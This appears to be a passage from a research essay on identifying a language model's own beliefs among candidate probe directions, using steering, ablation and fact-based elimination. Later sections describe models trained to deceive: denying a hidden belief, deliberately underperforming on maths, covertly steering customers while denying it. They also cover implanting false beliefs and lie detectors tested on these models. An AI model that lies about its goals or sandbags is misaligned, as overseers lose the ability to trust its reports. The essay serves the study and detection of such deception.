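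2. At the claim's full stop, steer along one candidate far enough to reverse that candidate's verdict.
3. Set a task that depends on the claim but doesn't mention it.
4. Repeat the task with other speakers and with the other candidates.

| Task | Reverse the model's own belief | Reverse common opinion | Reverse the astronomer's belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| An engineer calculates the panel's output in July | 935 → 1,069 watts | No change | No change |
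| A mission planner picks the month with the strongest sunlight in orbit | January → July | No change | No change |
| A pollster predicts what most people will say about the claim | No change | "True" → "False" | No change |
| The astronomer says when the Sun is nearest | No change | No change | Late autumn → summer |

The engineer and the planner are different speakers, but both need the fact. The astronomer also needs it if a story has him measure the Sun's apparent width with an accurate instrument, because the readings depend on the sky. Reversing the model's own belief should make his readings show a wider Sun in July than in January, while he still explains them with his own theory.

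Marks and Tegmark's measure also works for the calculation. If steering changes the engineer's answer from 935 to 1,042 watts, the effect is (1,042 − 935)/(1,069 − 935) ≈ 0.80. The experimenter can average the effect over speakers and compare the candidate directions.

The design needs three controls. First, steering at an unrelated sentence in the quiz shouldn't change the model's answer for the panel's output. Second, without steering, a prompt that tells the model to assume the Earth is closest in July should change the answer to about 1,069 watts. If it doesn't, the model isn't using the distance in its calculation, and the task can't test whether it reasons with the direction. Third, the experimenter should try writing "correct" beside the claim. If steering only has the same effect as this label, it has changed what the text seems to assert and not what the model believes.

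The experimenter can use the test without knowing the right answer, because an unsteered answer of 935 watts shows which verdict the model's calculation relies on. But the test looks for the belief that the model uses most widely, which may not be its default belief. The default assistant might repeat the popular error about the seasons in conversation and still calculate correctly. Reversing its stated view would then change what it tells a user, but its answer for the panel would still be 935 watts.

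### Steering the persona and watching the candidates

Researchers can also reverse the experiment by changing the persona and measuring how each candidate direction's score changes. Unlike changing the prompt, this keeps every word the same, so a change in score can't come from different wording.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) computed a suitable direction for each model by subtracting its average activation when fully role-playing characters from its average activation when answering as the default assistant. Steering away from the assistant made models more likely to adopt the character in the prompt. When told to act as a debugger, Qwen 3 32B normally gave its own name, but after steering it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Steering towards the assistant made models less likely to give harmful answers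 when a prompt asked them to play a harmful character.

Lu and colleagues also tested a gentler method, *activation capping*, which changes an activation only when its score on the axis falls below a chosen minimum τ:

h − v · min(v · h − τ, 0)

If τ is 5, an activation with a score of 3 moves up to 5, and one with a score of 7 stays the same. Applying this at several layers cut harmful answers by nearly 60% without reducing performance on four benchmarks.

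Those experiments scored behaviour, but an experimenter could also use them to test belief candidates. This proposal is practical because Lu and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B, the main model in both role-play studies described earlier. The experimenter would prompt the model to be the Ptolemaic astronomer, ask about the Earth's orbit, and steer the model towards the assistant and then away from it. If a candidate's score for "the Earth orbits the Sun" falls as the model takes on the astronomer's role, the candidate is probably following the speaker. If the score stays high, the candidate could still represent common opinion, as it could in tests that change the prompt.

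Steering can also change a candidate's score without changing the model's beliefs. If a is the assistant axis and v is the candidate direction, both with unit length, steering by αa changes the score along v by α(a · v). With a cosine of 0.1 between them and α = 20, the score changes by 2. To prevent this, the experimenter can remove the part of a that lies along each candidate before steering.

The assistant axis is also not specific to the astronomer. Llama and Gemma wrote mystical, poetic prose when steered far from the assistant, whatever role the prompt had given them. A direction from the default assistant to the astronomer would suit the test better, and the same method could produce it.

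### Pitfalls, and which ones have tested remedies

**Steering along one candidate direction also shifts overlapping ones.** In the earlier example, the two-entry activations (T, O) hold the model's own belief and common opinion. If the two agree on 90% of statements, the difference of means is (2, 1.6) when the experimenter sorts statements by the model's own belief and (1.6, 2) when sorting by common opinion. The cosine between these directions is 6.4/6.56 ≈ 0.98, so steering along one is almost the same as steering along the other.

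If the fitting data contain all four combinations of T and O equally often, the differences become (2, 0) and (0, 2), which no longer overlap. This should help, but the studies above don't test it for rival beliefs. The closest tested remedy is the search for refusal directions by Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, which kept only directions that barely affected one another.

Overlap with other computations also makes ablation results hard to interpret. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) studied a readable signal of errors in medical answers. About 88% of the signal was shared with computations that the task needed, and erasing it lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points. A drop in performance after ablation therefore doesn't show that the model was using the signal as a belief about its errors.

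**Other directions can compensate for an ablated one.** Ablating one of several noisy copies of a belief leaves the others. Removing the difference of means, as Roger did, deals with this at one layer, but later layers may recompute the belief from other information. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, also mention backup components, which are normally inactive but take over when an experimenter ablates something. None of the work described here offers a general remedy, so if ablating a direction has no effect, that is weak evidence that the model doesn't use it.

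**A large α damages the model.** In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), steering at right angles to a probe's direction also flipped many yes/no answers. The share of flipped answers generally levelled off at around half, as would be expected if the model had started to answer at random. A direction needs to outperform such controls, as the probe directions did there.

Sadeghi and Becker tested a further remedy, which is to compare directions at equal side effects instead of equal α. They measured the side effect on neutral sentences as the average of

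Σ p₀ ln(p₀/p₁)

where p₀ and p₁ are the probabilities of each possible next word before and after steering. If steering changes the chances of two words from 50% each to 60% and 40%, the side effect is about 0.02. They caution that two directions with equal effects on neutral text may still disrupt the task itself by different amounts.

**Swapping along a direction can engage a pathway that the model doesn't normally use.** Makelov and colleagues explain how this can happen. Suppose the activation is (1, 0) for text A and (−1, 0) for text B. The first entry distinguishes the texts, but later layers ignore it. They respond to the second entry, which is zero for both texts, so neither entry explains why the model treats A and B differently.

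Now swap only the score along v = (1, 1)/√2. The scores are 1/√2 for A and −1/√2 for B, so the formula gives

(−1, 0) + √2 · (1, 1)/√2 = (0, 1)

The second entry is now 1, a value it has in neither text, and the output changes. The direction v therefore seems to carry the difference between A and B, but the output changed only because the experiment activated a dormant pathway. Makelov and colleagues found cases of this in language models. They argue that it is less likely in the main activations that pass from layer to layer than inside the components between them. Wu and colleagues replied that such effects can still be meaningful.

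Swapping the whole activation exposes the problem, because it turns B's activation into (1, 0) without changing the output. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) turns this comparison into a check and tests it on many models and tasks. The experimenter divides the effect of swapping only the part along the direction by the effect of swapping the whole activation, and treats a ratio above 1 as no stronger evidence than a ratio of 1. If swapping that part changes the output but swapping the whole activation doesn't, the result is not evidence that the model uses that part.

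In one of their examples, a direction trained to change the answer moved it about three times as far as swapping the whole activation did. Most of the excess disappeared when they instead trained directions to match the effect of the whole swap. Difference-of-means directions, which are not trained, stayed close to that effect. Experimenters should therefore choose their candidate directions before measuring effects. Yu and colleagues searched for directions that switch a model's answers, so their directions need this check more than most.

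**Steering along the same direction can have opposite effects in different contexts.** Lampinen and colleagues found a direction that made Gemma answer "yes" more often in simple prompts. On questions about chakras, steering along it had one effect in an empty prompt and the opposite effect after the long conversation about chakras. In a test across speakers, a reversal like this could make a direction for the model's own belief look like one for a persona's belief. One possible precaution, also untested, is to steer first on a fact that every speaker accepts, such as that ice is frozen water. If steering makes the engineer less sure of this fact and the astronomer more sure, the experimenter can't compare their answers about the Sun.

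## How far can checkable facts narrow the choice?

Testing candidate directions by steering requires a separate set of tasks and controls for each one. Checking them against known facts first takes less work and can shorten the list. A direction that puts "copper conducts electricity" on its false side is probably not the model's belief, and an experimenter can discard it without changing any activations.

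### The elimination calculation

Suppose a list contains the model's own belief and K wrong candidates, each of which misclassifies at least a share d of the facts that people can check. The experimenter draws n of these facts independently and at random, and discards every candidate that gets one wrong. A wrong candidate survives a single fact with probability at most 1 − d, so it survives all n with probability at most

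(1 − d)ⁿ ≤ e^(−dn)

The probability that at least one of the K survives is at most K times this. It is no more than δ if

n ≥ ln(K/δ)/d

The table gives the number of facts needed to eliminate every wrong candidate with probability at least 99% (δ = 0.01).

| Wrong candidates | Each errs on 10% of facts | Each errs on 1% of facts |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 67 | 669 |
| 2²⁰ (about a million) | 185 | 1,847 |

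The number of candidates has little effect on how many facts are needed. Roger's estimate of 20 bits implies about a million candidates, but eliminating them takes less than three times as many facts as eliminating eight. The error rate matters much more, since candidates that are wrong a tenth as often take ten times as many facts to eliminate.

The facts have to be independent, so ten rewordings of one fact count as roughly one fact. The experimenter also needs facts that weren't used to train the candidates, because a linear probe can fit almost any labels on a few hundred examples.

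The share d depends on where the facts come from. In the earlier example of a test with 990 ordinary facts and ten popular misconceptions, a direction that tracks common opinion errs on 1% of the questions. Eliminating this rival with 99% probability takes ln(100)/0.01, or 461, random draws from the whole test, but only one draw if the experimenter draws only from the misconceptions.

### Rivals that no fact can eliminate

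If a rival agrees with the model's belief on everything people can check, d is zero and no number of facts can rule it out. For example, no test would rule out a simulated modern scientist who differs from the model only about life on Europa, or a human simulator that models the experimenter, who supplies the labels.

*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) lists other properties that a probe could track instead of truth. Well-chosen facts can rule out some of them. For example, a true statement that most people reject would rule out "true and commonly believed". However, "true and verifiable" will match every correct label, because people can only label statements that somebody has verified. A probe that tracked this property would mark a true but unverifiable claim about Europa as false, and there would be no label to check its answer against.

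Labels can also be wrong. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that one widely used set of scientific facts includes the doubtful claim that humans have five senses. If that claim is labeled true, checking against the label favors a direction that tracks common opinion over one that tracks better-informed belief.

### When the model is mistaken

Eliminating a candidate after one error also assumes that the model's own beliefs are always right. If the model is wrong about 2% of the facts, the direction that represents its beliefs passes 67 checks with probability 0.98⁶⁷ ≈ 0.26, and 185 checks with probability 0.98¹⁸⁵ ≈ 0.02. Checking more facts therefore makes the experimenter more likely to discard the right direction.

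The remedy is to keep every candidate whose error rate in the test is no higher than some threshold t. If a candidate's true error rate is r, the probability that its test result falls on the wrong side of t is at most e^(−nD), where

D = t ln(t/r) + (1 − t) ln[(1 − t)/(1 − r)]

Suppose the model's belief is wrong about 2% of facts, each wrong candidate is wrong about 10%, and the threshold is 5%. D is then about 0.0163 for the model's belief and 0.0167 for each wrong candidate. Keeping the total risk of a mistake below 1% takes about 410 facts with eight wrong candidates and about 1,110 with a million. This is about six times as many facts as would be needed if no errors were tolerated.

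The experimenter also has to guess how often the model is mistaken before knowing which direction represents its beliefs. That guess determines how many errors on the checkable facts a direction can make before it is ruled out. A strict limit could rule out the belief direction itself, but loosening it leaves more candidates to choose from.

The most accurate candidate isn't necessarily the right one either. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine a forecaster whose uncle is always wrong about the stock market. The forecaster can be accurate by reversing the uncle's predictions, but the resulting forecasts aren't what the uncle believes. A probe trained on labels could similarly correct a model's systematic mistakes.

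Choosing a direction by its accuracy can also favour one definition of belief over another. If the default assistant repeats a popular error but the model uses the right answer in its calculations, choosing the direction that matches the correct label discards the assistant's default belief, which an auditor needs to detect lies.

### Which facts separate the candidates?

A fact helps narrow the choice if the model probably gets it right and a particular rival direction gets it wrong. Facts that contradict popular misconceptions can help rule out a direction that tracks common opinion, but the model is especially likely to get these facts wrong because its training text repeats the misconceptions.

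For a persona, the experimenter needs questions that the persona is known to get wrong. The statement sets in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* are a good example to follow, because they vary whether a statement is true today independently of whether the persona would have accepted it.

| | Persona accepts it | Persona rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| **True today** | Doesn't separate them | Separates truth from the persona's view |
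| **False today** | Separates truth from the persona's view | Doesn't separate them |

Half the statements in each set concern the persona's own field, and half concern general knowledge of the era. Other sets cover modern subjects the persona could not have known. A direction for Darwin's beliefs should classify those modern statements with low confidence, whereas a direction for the model's own beliefs should do so with high confidence.

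The questions also need equal numbers of "Yes" and "No" answers, because otherwise a direction that favours "No" could look accurate. Von Klinski and colleagues had another model propose questions for each persona, try them on the role-playing models and revise them. This continued until they had 100 acceptable questions with balanced answers, or until ten rounds brought no improvement.

Statements about chance can eliminate overconfident candidates. Levinstein and Herrmann suggest describing an urn with six yellow balls and four purple ones, then testing the statement that a ball drawn at random is purple. The right score is 0.4, which a dogmatic persona would miss. This wouldn't be a fair test of a CCS probe, because the confidence term in its loss pushes every answer towards 0 or 1.

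Events that happened after training are useful because the model can't have copied their outcomes from its training text, but it also has no information about those outcomes. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, use this case to distinguish being mistaken from lying, since a model that is wrong about an event after its cutoff has no hidden correct answer for a detector to find.

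These questions therefore test forecasts, and even a good forecaster is often wrong. Suppose the model's own forecasts are right 70% of the time and those of eight rivals are right 60% of the time. By the calculation above, a threshold halfway between their error rates would require nearly 1,300 questions.

A model with a very early cutoff would supply many more such questions. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained a 7.24-billion-parameter model on text written before 1913 and built a test from 2,344 historical events. Strict elimination is risky with such a model. The model presumably learned from its sources that continents don't move, so a modern label would count against its real belief.

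### Probes that failed on the word "not"

An early experiment by Levinstein and Herrmann shows how much the choice of facts matters. Using LLaMA 30b, they rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probes, which are small neural networks, and trained them on labelled statements about subjects such as animals, cities and inventions. They then tested the probes on statements about scientific facts, a subject left out of the training, and on the same kind of statements with "not" added.

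| Layer | Facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, after more varied training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 82.6% | 40.8% | 52.6% |
| Fourth from last | 82.1% | 37.3% | 56.8% |
| Eighth from last | 81.0% | 37.3% | 60.1% |

The training data for the last column also included the original scientific facts and 550 negated statements about companies. Accuracy rose but stayed close to chance.

If a feature errs on about 60% of negated facts, checking it against eight of them would eliminate it with 99% probability. Affirmative statements might not have eliminated it, however many were checked, because it looked like a reasonable truth detector on those.

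CCS did no better when Levinstein and Herrmann trained it on pairs of a statement and its negation. It reached a very low loss, but its accuracy was between 50% and 57%. At the fourth layer from the end, its average output was 0.990 for affirmative sentences and 0.012 for negated ones, although about half of each were true. The probe was detecting the word "not", even after normalisation that should have hidden it.

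These results are from 2023 and concern one old model. Jayabahu cites 2024 work that found that affirmative statements alone produce a mixture of a general truth direction and one that depends on negation, and that adding negated statements separates the two. Better training facts fixed this problem, but they don't help with properties such as "true and verifiable".

### Should labels train the probe or test it?

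In the comments on Burns's 2022 proposal, Christiano and Burns discussed how to combine labels with consistency. Christiano argued that adding whatever labels are available could only make an unsupervised method more likely to work. But he thought that if the method needs the labels to perform well, one should probably assume that it is overfitting to peculiarities of the labelled examples. He wasn't sure whether it was better to train on consistency and validate with labels, do the reverse, or do something else.

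Burns didn't understand what validating with consistency would involve, and thought it would add little information to find that a probe trained on labels was consistent in ways people could check.

Results from the probes that failed on negated statements suggest that the check can be more useful than Burns expected. At the eighth layer from the end, accuracy was 81.0% on facts and 37.3% on negated facts. If the two sets are comparable, the probe must have classified a statement correctly and its negation incorrectly in at least 81.0 − 37.3 = 43.7% of pairs, classifying both as true or both as false. An experimenter could have noticed this without labelling any negated sentences.

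Failing the consistency check can show that a probe is broken. Passing it is much weaker evidence that the probe has found the model's own belief, because common opinion and the astronomer's view are consistent too. Labels on checkable facts can at least rule out views that get those facts wrong.

This favours keeping some labels for testing. Choosing one of eight finished candidates takes only three bits of information from the labels, so there is little room for overfitting, far less than when training a probe with 4,096 weights on the same labels. But labels can't select a direction that the unsupervised search never found, as could happen on COPA, where pleasantness was more prominent than the correct answer. A sensible compromise is to use some labels to train extra candidates and the rest to eliminate candidates from the combined list.

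### Implanting a false belief

On ordinary facts, a capable model's beliefs usually match both the truth and expert opinion. Researchers can separate belief from the other two by training the model to believe a false claim, such as that cakes bake at 450°F rather than 350°F. If the training works, a direction that tracks the model's beliefs should score the claim as true, while one that tracks the truth should score it as false.

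Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, studied how deeply models hold such beliefs. They tried to implant 24 false facts, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B and one at a time, in three ways:

- *Prompting*: a system prompt presents the false fact as convincingly as possible. They wrote 20 prompts for each fact and kept the best.
- *Mechanistic editing*: an algorithm makes targeted changes to the weights that link a subject to a fact.
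- *Synthetic document fine-tuning* (SDF): the model trains on 40,000 generated documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, from a world where the false fact is true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

They tested whether the model used the false fact in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. They also tested whether it kept the belief under pressure. In one test, they told the model in a prompt that it had just learned something false and should answer from first principles. In another, they had a second model argue against the false fact for four turns.

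Mechanistic editing did poorly throughout. Prompted models used the false fact in related tasks but often abandoned it when challenged. SDF models used the fact and usually defended it, unless it contradicted basic knowledge. Giving a reasoning model up to about 1,200 tokens to think critically about six implanted facts made almost no difference.

Slocum and colleagues then trained a truth probe on general knowledge and counted how often it labeled the implanted claim true and the real fact false. It usually did so for both prompted and SDF models, except on the most blatant falsehoods. The probe therefore labeled claims true even though the prompted models gave them up under pressure. A direction that passes this test may track what the model is temporarily assuming rather than what it would keep asserting under pressure.

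In a stricter test, researchers checked whether *any* linear direction could separate implanted falsehoods from truths. They implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in Llama 3.1 8B and included 20 other subjects that they had left alone. They trained a probe to tell true from false on 59 of the 60 and tested it on the remaining one, leaving out each in turn. Because some implants were true, the probe could not succeed just by detecting synthetic training.

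| Kind of false fact | Example | Did the probe identify SDF facts as false? |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the training cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | No |
| Event before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Not for three of five |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane | Yes |
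| Blatant error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Yes |

A probe can distinguish a claim from others even if the model doesn't disbelieve it. Slocum and colleagues found that one of the stricter probes relied partly on features for hypothetical scenarios and for how normal a text seems. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages did, which could explain part of the result.

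Implanted facts also may not distinguish a model's own belief from common opinion. The synthetic documents include textbooks and news reports that treat the false fact as common knowledge. A model trained on them may learn both that cakes bake at 450°F and that everyone thinks so, in which case the directions for its own belief and for common opinion would change together. The documents could separate the two by saying that most people still wrongly think cakes bake at 350°F, but none of the experiments described here did this.

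### How much of the original belief survives?

Training a model to assert something false may leave the true belief in place. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) measures this with a truth probe:

surviving belief = (average score of the true statements − average score of the false ones)/s

Here s is the standard deviation of scores on unrelated prompts. If the truth averages 1.4, the falsehood averages −0.2 and s is 0.8, the difference divided by s is 2, so the truth ranks well above the falsehood. If training changes the averages to 0.2 and 0.6, the result is −0.5 and the falsehood ranks higher.

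Some models in the study learned to assert a false fact and never admit that it was false, while others learned from text describing a world where it was true. Models tended to become more misaligned the further the probe still scored the true fact above the false one, although a false fact about Pluto was an exception. This link with behaviour is some evidence that the probe measured more than wording.

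Other work confirms that a belief can pass some tests of depth and fail others. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes training a model to accept whatever facts its prompt contains. This worked better than ordinary prompting, but the beliefs gave way under repeated objections more easily than those SDF had implanted one at a time.

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) adapts the depth tests to a belief about *reward hacking*, or exploiting flaws in a task to score well. Implanting the belief did not prevent the model from becoming misaligned when later training rewarded such hacks. An implanted belief may therefore fail to affect later learning as its designers hoped, though an ordinary belief might have failed too.

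### Models with verified hidden beliefs

Researchers can also train a model to hold a belief and deny it. The denial is a labelled lie, so a direction for the model's belief should score it as false. This works only if the model holds the belief. A model trained to call the sky green might believe it, or might just have learned to produce those words. *Did you lie?*, by Cooney, Africa and Irving, surveyed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to deceive, and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were trained to deny.

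They therefore trained 13 models of their own, based on Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B. One type believes that the user is female but denies knowing the user's gender. Another deliberately does badly at maths questions in English. To train each model, they gave the original model a prompt describing the hidden behaviour and recorded its answers and reasoning. Another model made small corrections to these, and they trained on the corrected text without the prompt.

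To check the beliefs, Cooney and colleagues discarded any answer for which a trained model's written reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief. They also set new tasks that depended on the belief without asking about it, such as translating "I went to the bakery" into French, where the verb ending can reveal the speaker's gender. The Qwen 3.5 models acted on the intended gender in 60% of cases, and the Qwen 3.6 models did so in 78%. On 94% of new maths questions, the maths models reasoned about underperforming.

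They then compared lie detectors on these models and on lies that models were prompted to tell. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers correctly labeled honest. Guessing at random would score about 0.5.

| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on honest and deceptive instructions | 0.85 | 0.52 |
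| Probe on a follow-up question about lying | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier using answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

Part of the drop came from badly placed thresholds. Both probes still had an AUROC of 0.75 on trained lies, so their scores carried some information. Training also seems to have made the probe on the follow-up question worse, because its AUROC reached 0.85 when a prompt, rather than training, produced the same secret about gender. The researchers retrained every detector on each model, so an outdated direction can't explain this.

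A separate model that read the written reasoning reached 0.82. But this comparison was partly circular, because the researchers had discarded the trained models' answers when the reasoning didn't reveal the belief. More generally, confirming that a model is lying requires a method that already detects the lie, so any test set built this way leaves out lies that no available method can detect.

### Larger probes and a belief that depends on the user

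In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) got much better results on seven of these models, all based on Qwen 3.6. They trained probes on about 153,000 conversations from a dataset in which half the conversations contained a falsehood that the context exposed. Their most flexible probe was a small neural network that took input from several layers and many words at once.

They tested eight models, one of which they trained themselves. The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five models, 0.81 and 0.83 on the two about gender, and 0.63 on the maths model. It rose to 0.93 on the maths model when the conversation included an example of the hidden behaviour. They suggest that this model may not believe it has the goal until it sees such an example.

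In one comparison, two models gave the same denial of having a particular goal, but only one of them had it and was therefore lying. With the written reasoning removed, the probe separated the two with an AUROC of 0.995. No direction for common opinion or expert knowledge could do this, because neither includes information about which model has the goal.

However, the probe had little advantage over measuring how likely the model was to admit the lie when asked. The median AUROC across the eight models was 0.908 for the probe and 0.913 for this simpler method.

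Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model that secretly steers business customers towards a fictional company that rents out computer chips, but behaves normally with free users. It denies having this goal to both groups. The probe caught 94% of its lies to business customers, with 2% false alarms, but flagged only 2% of its denials to free users. The persona serving free users may not believe it has the goal. If so, labelling both denials as lies would wrongly count against a direction that correctly tracks what the active persona believes.

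They also tested beliefs that nobody had implanted. They kept exam questions that a model answered the same way ten times out of ten, then added a hint from an answer key, which sometimes changed the model's answer. A probe read the activations after the question "Would you have given the same answer without the answer key?" On Qwen models with at least 9 billion parameters, the most flexible probe and the simpler method were both close to perfect.

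The labels in this test come from the model's earlier answers rather than from the facts, so the test still works when the model is mistaken. The most informative questions would be those the model gets wrong all ten times, because its belief then differs from the truth. Von Klinski and colleagues discarded such questions for a different purpose.

A hint can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen and then struggled to make the model drop the claim, though it readily gave up less plausible roles. Asking the model whether it would have given the same answer without the answer key avoids some of this problem, since "yes" is false even if the key persuaded the model.

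### Do results on implanted beliefs carry over?

Smith and colleagues argue that special training does little to solve the problem of identifying a model's beliefs. A model trained to answer wrongly after a trigger might represent its answer as false, or it might have learned that the trigger changes which answer is right. Researchers can't tell which from the training data alone.

Slocum and colleagues couldn't separate the most plausible implanted beliefs from truths with a linear probe, which is the best evidence that implanted beliefs resemble ordinary ones. They also found that implanted beliefs were at least as deep in larger models. But the most plausible implants concerned events after the model's training cutoff, so the model had no settled belief to replace. Choosing between candidate directions is hardest when the model also represents a rival answer, such as a popular misconception.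 The implants closest to that case contradicted something the model already knew, and they were easier to distinguish from genuine knowledge.

The verified models have similar limits. They learned to lie from answers generated with a prompt, and Cooney and colleagues warn that lies arising elsewhere in training may look different inside a model. Thirteen models is also a small sample. Even if a detector had worked on all 13 and they had been independent, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate on similar models would be 1 − 0.05^(1/13) ≈ 21%. These models share two closely related starting points, so they provide less evidence than 13 independent ones would.

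Researchers have begun to vary when a belief enters the model. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) trains a model further on pretraining-style documents, then transfers what it learned to the finished chat version. It compares the result with standard SDF and with beliefs installed midway through training.

The model with a 1913 cutoff would allow a more direct test. It should have acquired many false beliefs from ordinary training on a large body of text. Researchers could implant other false beliefs in it, choose a direction using only those, and see whether the direction also scores the inherited errors as true. They would first need to confirm from the model's answers and calculations that it holds each inherited error, because its sources may have disagreed. Success would show that the direction follows the model's mistakes as well as its knowledge. But most of these mistakes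 would have been common in 1913, so a direction for the common opinion of that year would also pass.
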